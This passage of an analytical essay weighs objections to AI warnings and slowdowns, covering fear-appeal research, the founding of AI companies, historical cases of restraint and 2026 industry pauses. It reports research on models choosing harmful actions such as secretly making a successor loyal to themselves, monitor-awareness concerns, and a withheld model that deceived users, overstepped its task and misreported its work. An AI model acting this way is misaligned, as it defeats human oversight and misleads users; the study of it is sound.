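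How a slowdown affects competition depends on its design. Suppose the leading company's best model has 10 units of capability, its rival's has 8, and each company gains 2 units a year. If a rule capped both companies' models at 11 units, after a year the leader would be at 11 and the rival at 10, so the gap would halve. If the rule instead limited each company to gaining 1 unit a year, they would be at 11 and 9. The gap would still be 2 units, but the rival would need two years instead of one to reach the leader's current level.

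A company that cared only about protecting its lead would therefore choose the speed limit. Pachocki's common limits are closer to a ceiling. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same trigger would slow the leader and let others catch up. These proposals don't fit the charge of self-interest well. Amodei's call for limits on copying models fits it better, because weaker developers catch up partly by copying, though such limits could also keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

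Exempting small companies makes substitution easier, because investors and engineers can move to a company that the law doesn't cover. This matters more as training gets cheaper and small developers become able to build dangerous models. Governments could avoid the problem by testing every sufficiently capable model and paying for the tests when the developer is small. Small companies would then meet the same safety standard without the fixed cost.

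## Whether warnings bring about what they warn against

Critics argue that warnings about AI can backfire in several ways. Alarm may put audiences off or draw attention away from harms that are already happening. It may advertise the technology to people who then build it. AI models may also learn to misbehave by reading about AI that misbehaves. Warnings bind nobody, so unlike rules they can't drive companies abroad or push them towards a loophole.

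### Do frightening messages put people off?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger. Critics worry that frightened people will protect themselves by ignoring the message or dismissing whoever sent it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 samples and about 27,000 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none.

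On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction they recommended. This modest effect would put the typical person who saw the warning at about the 61st percentile of the people who didn't. The effect was 0.43 for messages that also told people they could do something about the danger or that doing it would work, and 0.21 for messages that didn't.

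Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfire and found none. Intense fear worked about as well as moderate fear, although only 21 samples tested this. Messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning, came closest to backfiring. Their average effect was −0.11, which could easily be chance. Results varied a lot between studies, though, so a particular warning can still backfire.

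*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents of fear appeals argue that fear triggers defensive reactions and helps only in rare cases. People also don't always do what they say they will. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination. This is evidence that fear appeals sometimes have no effect, but not that they backfire.

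Most of these messages were about health, where a frightened person can get an injection or stop smoking. Someone frightened by AI has no such remedy, so 0.21 is probably a better guide than 0.43, and even that may be too high. Philip Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not kept people mobilized, and that people become more concerned when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners might do better by asking for something specific, such as a letter to a legislator about a particular bill.

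The idea that unwelcome messages backfire owes much of its popularity to separate research on correcting false beliefs. In 2005 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students a mock news article about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, with a correction added to some versions. Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who saw no correction agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons before the American invasion, compared with 64 percent of those who saw one. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect" and found another in an experiment about tax cuts. But the first result came from only 33 conservatives, and three of their five experiments showed no such effect. *Processing political misinformation* notes that when Nyhan and Reifler tested a correction about the weapons again in 2006, conservatives moved towards the truth.

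Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that reliably backfired. Poynter (2016) described an early version of the study, which covered 36 issues and found the effect on only one, the Iraqi weapons again. Even there, the effect disappeared when the correction was worded more simply. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to reproduce a similar effect for myths about vaccines.

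In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) writes that backfire effects are extremely rare, and that journalists and other researchers had read far too much into the original study. He thinks the bigger problem is that corrections wear off. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who believed this had fallen back to its earlier level.

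Corrections differ from warnings, but research on both tests much the same suspicion, that people who hear something unwelcome will hold their existing views more firmly. Researchers looked hard for this effect in both cases and found little, which is strong evidence against a general backlash among the public. It is weaker evidence about powerful individuals, because survey averages don't show how one person will react. President Trump called the AI warnings of September 2026 a hoax, but he had been pushing for faster AI since January 2025, so his reaction is poor evidence that the warnings turned him against safety measures.

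### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This is a jeopardy objection. It claims that the warnings draw attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. It has the same form as the argument from distraction that Sunstein found in the debate over nudges.

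In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, either all about AI as a threat to humanity, all about its present harms, or all about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

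The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second increase could be due to chance given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

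One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance after correction. The difference disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in their larger third experiment.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about discrimination or unemployment, at least straight away. But people can rate every risk as worrying, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says her experiments count against distraction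 in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

The way to settle the institutional question is to measure how much attention present harms get, rather than their share of attention. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a year about AI, 60 of them on present harms. Warnings about catastrophe then make AI a bigger subject, and the paper runs 300 articles, 90 of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 60 to 30 percent, but readers get 30 more articles on present harms. Warnings crowd out coverage of present harms only if there are fewer articles on those harms than there would have been without the warnings.

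Legislators, at least, can address both catastrophic risks and more immediate harms. California's governor signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks, in September 2025. Two weeks later he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The European Union put rules on AI in hiring and policing into the same act as its rules on systemic risk. These examples count against the view that one subject excludes the other, though they don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

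Some critics blame the companies more than the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) grants that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent. The success of their products seems a more likely reason.

### Did warnings recruit the builders?

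Warning people that a technology could be enormously powerful also advertises it. This does harm only if the warning reaches someone who can build the technology and didn't already appreciate its power, and that person then builds it sooner or more dangerously than others would have.

The usual precedent is a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Scientists had announced the discovery of nuclear fission that January, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, feared that Germany would use fission to make a bomb. He drafted the letter with Einstein to alert Roosevelt. It mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port.

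Roosevelt heard about the letter in October and set up a committee, which approved $6,000 for uranium and graphite. Little happened for two years. In Britain, scientists calculated that a bomb would need less than ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium instead of several tons. Their reports, and lobbying by the physicist Mark Oliphant, did more than the letter to persuade the Americans. Roosevelt approved a full-scale effort in January 1942, and the Army took on the work that June.

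Germany never came close to building the bomb that Szilard feared. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* says the German Army Ordnance Office took over uranium research on 1 September 1939, after German scientists had written their own letters about uranium's military uses. Roosevelt had not yet seen Einstein's letter, so it could not have provoked them. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, the office decided to continue laboratory work but not to attempt the industrial effort a bomb required. Germany spent that kind of money on rockets instead. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says that significant German work stopped in June 1942, the month the American Army got involved. German scientists never achieved a chain reaction and had no method of enriching uranium.

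Einstein regretted the letter, telling *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing". But it is a weak example of a warning that accidentally led people to build what it warned against. Szilard meant it to win American government support for the research, and that support came slowly and mainly for other reasons. The letter also didn't give away a secret, since a German physicist published articles on the uses of nuclear energy the summer it was written.

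### The founding of the AI companies

The evidence that warnings recruited people is much better for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s. In February 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably enjoying the irony, but he co-founded OpenAI, so he is a good witness on it.

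Other participants' statements fit his account. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has described preparing for a brief conversation with the investor Peter Thiel around the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Elon Musk publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He has said he helped start OpenAI because he thought Google's Larry Page didn't take safety seriously. Jaan Tallinn, who led the first big investment in Anthropic in 2021, has said Yudkowsky's writing drew him into the subject.

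So people worried about AI helped to found and fund three of the leading companies. These statements can't show whether AI would have come later without their involvement. Altman addressed that question in a 2015 email to Musk, which became public through their lawsuit. He wrote that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not", and he thought someone other than Google should develop it first, though he had an obvious interest in believing this.

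Much of what made modern AI possible came from people who did not take up the work in response to warnings about AI. Nvidia developed its chips for video games. In 2012, a group at the University of Toronto showed that neural networks running on these chips could far outperform other methods of recognizing images. In 2017, researchers at Google who were working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

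If one company had never existed, progress would have depended on the next fastest. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. By the end of 2021, Huawei, Naver, AI21 Labs and DeepMind had all described language models of similar size or larger. That suggests OpenAI led by one to two years, but it could have accelerated AI by more or less than that. The others had read about GPT-3 and knew that the approach worked, so without OpenAI they might have taken longer. But OpenAI's researchers would have worked elsewhere. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google and might well have pursued the same ideas there.

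ChatGPT is the best evidence for a real acceleration. Google had a capable chatbot before November 2022 but had held back from a general release. It released one a few months after OpenAI's success, and investors poured money into the whole field. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation than the broader charge that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment. It suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment first, and the faster development then made more people worry.

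The early warnings probably brought AI forward somewhat, perhaps by months or a few years, though nobody has measured it. They backfired only if the harm from that speedup outweighed their benefits for safety. The warnings also led to most of the early research on controlling AI, including a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers on training AI from human preferences, a method that later helped make chatbots both safer and more useful. Someone who thinks the extra speed was very dangerous and the research achieved little can reasonably conclude that the warnings backfired, with an offset ratio above 1.

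Even so, it would not follow that warnings recruit builders now. In 2010 few investors took AGI seriously, so they could learn something from a warning. Today every large technology company and government knows how powerful AI might become, and everyone else hears it from the companies' advertising. A new essay about the dangers is unlikely to reach a capable builder who hadn't already thought of building powerful AI.

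### Does writing about bad AI make AI worse?

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text describes AI that lies, seizes power or resists being switched off. A model told it is an AI assistant might use those descriptions to predict how an AI assistant behaves. Researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Only the text about AI differed between the models. The researchers trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, including fiction about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. For the third and fourth, they used the ordinary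 text plus a small share, about 1 percent, of documents written by other models. These documents showed AI systems choosing harmful actions in the third model's training text and good actions in the fourth's.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting for an AI with goals of its own. In one scenario, adapted from the forecast *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself instead of its developers. The artificial documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the lessons carried over. The models chose the harmful action this often:

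| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI therefore affects how models answer such questions. Removing it lowered the rate of harmful choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But random guessing would produce the harmful choice half the time, so a rate of 45 percent may reflect indifference as much as bad intentions.

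Adding more bad examples had surprisingly little effect. The third model was trained on about 5.5 billion extra tokens of AI behaving badly, roughly as much text as 40,000 long books. Its rate of harmful choices rose six points on questions that matched those documents and did not rise on the others. Since that much text had so little effect, one more essay about dangerous AI should have almost none.

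Companies also train models further before release to make them helpful and safe, and Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same further training. Afterwards, the model that had read ordinary text still chose the harmful action on 34 percent of the article questions when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 9 percent for the model that had read about good AI. The model that had read extra bad examples also chose harmful actions less often than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that further training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has seen it clearly. Adding the bad examples late in training instead of throughout did cause a lasting increase in harmful choices, so developers should be careful about what a model reads near the end.

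Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, with only one training run for each condition. They also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use heavily. Still, something similar has happened in a much larger model. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it were in a fictional scenario from the company's own research on deceptive AI. Transcripts from that research had ended up in the training data.

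The experiment gives little support to the view that safety researchers should publish less about how AI might go wrong. The filter blocked about 9 percent of the training documents, including general discussion of AI as well as warnings, and the model still chose the harmful action 31 percent of the time. Even if everyone who worries about AI stopped writing, the novels, films and news reports would remain. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering and didn't require anyone to stop publishing. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

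The good examples also depended on knowing what could go wrong. Many show an AI considering a harmful action, explaining why it would be wrong and choosing the alternative. Somebody had to think of the harmful action first, and Tice and colleagues took many of their scenarios from people who write about AI risk.

The case for keeping some technical details out of training data is stronger. A model that has read exactly how its developer monitors its reasoning might work out when it isn't being monitored. Researchers can still publish such work for people to read if they include a standard string of characters that marks the document for exclusion from training data. This relies on developers checking for the string.

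Adding good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, but it doesn't require training a new model from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added the examples only in a short stage at the end of pretraining, the model chose the harmful action 15.2 percent of the time after further training, compared with 13.2 percent when they added them throughout pretraining. A company could do the same with a model it has almost finished, no matter how much people have written about dangerous AI.

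## Whether warnings and restraint are futile

A warning about AI may achieve nothing even if it does no harm. People who make this objection usually mean that nobody will act on the warning, that someone else will build the technology anyway, or that the technology cannot be stopped. They often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

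| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is still possible if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will act on the warning | The people able to act have heard it, and their interests or beliefs will keep them from acting in time | Better evidence or a change of government gets a response later |
| Someone else will build it anyway | Others have the skills, money and equipment, and would finish soon afterwards | A delay as long as the others' lag, or an agreement that covers them too |
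| It cannot be stopped | No mixture of laws, treaties and costs could hold back every capable group for good | A delay, and some influence over how people build it |

The claim that a technology cannot be stopped is the hardest to establish, and it often matters least because many proposals aim only at delay. The AI Futures Project, for example, accepts that people will eventually build superintelligence but wants to put it off until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If a product kills 1,000 people a year, introducing it ten years later saves 10,000 lives even if everyone ends up using it. But if AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a single catastrophe whenever it arrives, a ten-year delay leaves the chance at 20 percent unless somebody uses the time to reduce it.

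Claims that a technology is inevitable are also hard to test unless they include a date. Without one, someone making the claim can describe every case of restraint as a delay that hasn't ended yet.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places then banned the fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public too. He predicted that the harm would build so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

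The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further government research because the harm might take longer to appear. Sales resumed in 1926. The government left most of the research to Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist paid by the industry, and by 1936 about 90 percent of American petrol contained lead.

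The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. By then the geochemist Clair Patterson had argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural, and the new Environmental Protection Agency had legal power to regulate fuels. Carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol, because lead would have ruined their catalytic converters. Between 1976 and 1980 the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

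For almost 50 years after 1926, nobody acted on Henderson's warning, but that did not mean leaded petrol was impossible to stop. Henderson deserves only a little of the credit for its removal, which took new evidence, a new agency and a change in the industry's interests. The delay also did great harm. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

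The lead case is an optimistic comparison for AI for two reasons. A country that banned leaded petrol got cleaner air whatever its neighbours did, but a country that stops building dangerous AI is still exposed to other countries' models. Lead also did its damage slowly enough that governments could correct the mistake after half a century.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), collected examples of technologies that people had limited or avoided despite some incentive to use them. They include human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and many kinds of medical research. In 1979, American regulators prohibited group A streptococcus in certain vaccines because of safety concerns and did not lift the rule until 2005, although the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year worldwide. So restraint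 can last for decades, even when it may be a mistake. The list doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace was looking for cases where it had.

Editing the genes of human embryos is one of the best-documented cases. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on. The CRISPR technique made editing cheap and fairly precise from 2012, and in April 2015 a Chinese group reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, scientists at an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed to it.

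In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos anyway, to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. He had kept the work secret from the public, though several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not stop him. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but his government called it premature and he did not go ahead. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on embryo editing in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it. By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed another birth.

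The claim that someone else would do it came true within three years, but no race followed. He Jiankui's announcement probably strengthened restraint, since China then made the practice a crime. A ban that fails once can still prevent nearly all the harm if the harm grows with the number of violations, and three edited children are far fewer than there might have been. With AI, a single violation could defeat the purpose of a ban if one badly controlled model can cause a catastrophe.

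The incentives to edit embryos were also weaker than they look. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one, and editing can cause unintended changes that nobody can reverse in the child. Few clinics would make much money from editing soon. In 2025 several start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing, and one had about $30 million. If the technique becomes safe and profitable, the ban will be much harder to maintain over the next ten years than it was over the past ten.

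### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew that this could disrupt payrolls, banks and power stations, and some failures came before 2000. In 1997 a greengrocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion checking and repairing their systems.

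When the date came, very little went wrong. The Pentagon lost part of its ability to process satellite images for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Many people concluded that the warnings had been exaggerated. But little also goes wrong when a warning is accurate and people act on it successfully, so the outcome alone can't show whether the warnings were exaggerated.

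Comparing countries seems to offer a way around this problem. Italy and Russia prepared late and spent relatively little, but neither had serious trouble. The American government had been worried enough to let embassy staff and their families leave Russia and three of its neighbours. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending in countries such as Australia had been unnecessary, and that repairing most systems only if they failed would have been cheaper.

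The comparison is good evidence that some of the extra spending was wasted, but it doesn't measure what the warning achieved. Software companies sent corrected products to customers everywhere, and countries that started late could copy repairs that others had already tested. Suppose each country would have had 100 serious failures without any warning. Corrected software prevents 70 in each country, and a careful country prevents another 25 through its own checks. The careful country then has five failures and the careless one has 30. The difference of 25 understates the warning's effect, because it prevented 95 failures in one country and 70 in the other. Russia also relied less on computers than the United States did, so it faced less risk to begin with.

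Tests run before the deadline provide better evidence. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see which faults were real and how serious they were. Safety tests on AI models can provide similar evidence, although a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Quiggin's advice to wait and repair things as they fail is sensible for a payroll system, but it doesn't help with a failure that nobody can undo.

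### What the 2023 letter achieved

In March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

No company paused, and no government forced one to. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, had registered his own AI company that March and announced it in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also criticized the letter, and nothing suggests OpenAI had changed its plans because of it. Even some people who worry about AI thought the letter was unwise. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence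 of Technology*, calls the letter a mistake and notes that he said so at the time.

The clearest later effect of the letter is in Europe. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act publicly replied to it. They disagreed with its more alarming statements but shared some of its concerns, promised rules designed for the most general models, and called for an international summit. The Act did include such rules. But European legislators were already discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, so the letter at most helped to strengthen or speed up an effort already under way. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, but that is much harder to trace to the letter.

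A warning can also shape later requests. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked for less than the 2023 letter did, and many of them worked for the companies that had ignored it. What they had seen of newer models probably influenced them more than the three-year-old letter did.

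### Amodei's change of position

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei made all three futility claims and called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even the simple measures Anthropic wanted, because there was so much money to be made. If one company did not build powerful AI, he argued, others would do so almost as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He also thought the technology had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, or perhaps since people learned to control fire.

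These claims vary in quality. The remark about fire is a stock objection that applies equally well to leaded petrol and gene-edited babies. The point about policymakers was a fair description of Washington at the time but a poor basis for a forecast. There is evidence for the point about other companies, since competitors have repeatedly matched the leading models within months. Amodei did see room for "a slight moderation" in the pace, because democracies could deny autocracies the chips they need and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

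His position then changed in stages. On 4 June Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if companies elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The suggestion met with some mistrust. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Later in the summer Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote, "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", as quoted in Sloan (2026), *Pacing consensus*. On 12 September Amodei published his own call to slow down.

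The two reasons he gave, self-improving AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents, explain why he now thought slowing down was more urgent, but not why it had become more feasible. Chinese developers had as much reason to carry on as in January, and there was still no way to enforce an agreement with them. But attitudes had changed inside the leading companies, including Amodei's own, and in January he had partly been predicting what people like him would do.

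The reversal is also narrower than it sounds. Amodei still opposes any pause that isn't global and verifiable. In January he wanted democracies to use a lead of a few years to proceed cautiously, and the extra "year or two" he hoped for in September is not very different.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. It also did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it reported what it had done,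 according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is direct evidence against the claim that companies will never act on a warning. OpenAI had a finished product that it expected to be a major improvement at working without human help, and it canceled the launch because of its own test results. But safety and commercial interest partly coincided, since customers don't want an agent that misleads them about what it has done. OpenAI also had other products to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision kept one model from the public and delayed the next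 release by about a month.

Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by six weeks is somewhat better evidence of a company holding back when it had something to lose. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and that Amodei said no security incident had forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half of Anthropic's lead.

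None of this has visibly slowed AI overall. Amodei himself said in September that progress had been drastically faster since the summer, and Lifland expects the six-week delay to gain only a few days, which suggests that such steps do little. The government has not added much. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord six companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

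AI might have advanced even faster without restraint, so rapid progress doesn't prove that restraint is futile. But it does mean that the warnings have so far affected which models companies release, and how carefully they train them, much more than how fast AI advances overall.

### When pessimism fulfils itself

A company that believes its competitors will never hold back has a reason not to hold back either, and its competitors can then point to it as proof that they were right. In a January essay quoted by Zvi, Amodei called the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The same could be true of the belief that nobody can slow AI down, particularly when the head of a leading laboratory holds it.

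Whether it is true depends on what each company would want if it could trust the others. Suppose two companies each choose whether to hold back or race, and the numbers show how well one of them does:

| | Competitor holds back | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 7 | 4 |

Here both companies do best if they both hold back. If *q* is the chance that the competitor holds back, the company does better by holding back when 10*q* is greater than 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 57 percent. With the same payoffs, two companies will hold back if they trust each other and race if they don't. Pessimism is therefore self-fulfilling, and reliable information about the competitor's plans could end the race.

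Now suppose that racing while the competitor holds back is worth 12 instead of 7, because the winner takes the whole market. Racing is then better whatever the competitor does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In this case the incentives make the pessimists right, so reassurance is useless. A penalty can still change the outcome. If a fine lowers a company's payoffs from racing by 3 points, to 9 and 1, holding back becomes the better choice when *q* is above 50 percent.

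Pessimism is also more likely to be correct when there are more competitors. Suppose holding back is worthwhile only if everyone does it, and each of five competitors is independently 90 percent likely to hold back. The chance that all five will is 59 percent, which is just high enough to make holding back the better choice in the table's example. A sixth competitor lowers the chance to 53 percent, and racing becomes the better choice even though each company is still 90 percent likely to hold back.

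People have misjudged rival countries in this way before, as Szilard did with the German bomb and some Soviet officials did with American biological weapons. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

It isn't clear which table describes the AI companies. Their leaders say they would slow down if the others did, which fits the first table, but they could say so without meaning it, and the huge sums at stake fit the second. Amodei thinks restraint can spread even without an agreement. He says that people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This probably works for practices that help with recruitment, such as publishing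 safety research, but it is less likely to work for giving up a lead, because the competitor gains most by not doing the same.

Lifland proposes testing whether China would join a slowdown. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This plan risks part of the American lead, but it would test a belief that both sides now mostly take for granted. Amodei's offer to support a joint pause is a much weaker test, because he can't commit the American government to one, and Trump has rejected even a slowdown.

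## Whether accelerating AI defeats its own aims

People who want to speed up AI expect to get its benefits sooner, to keep the United States ahead of China, and to learn how to make AI safe by using it. A critic can accept all these aims and still argue that going faster will defeat them. This objection needs the same support as an objection to a pause, including a mechanism, an estimate of the effect's size, and a counterfactual.

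Accelerating AI could bring very large benefits. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American GDP, so GDP is roughly $34 trillion. If AI eventually raised output by 5 percent, reaching that level a year sooner would be worth about $1.7 trillion. Curing diseases sooner might be worth more, as in Bostrom's calculation of the lives lost to delay.

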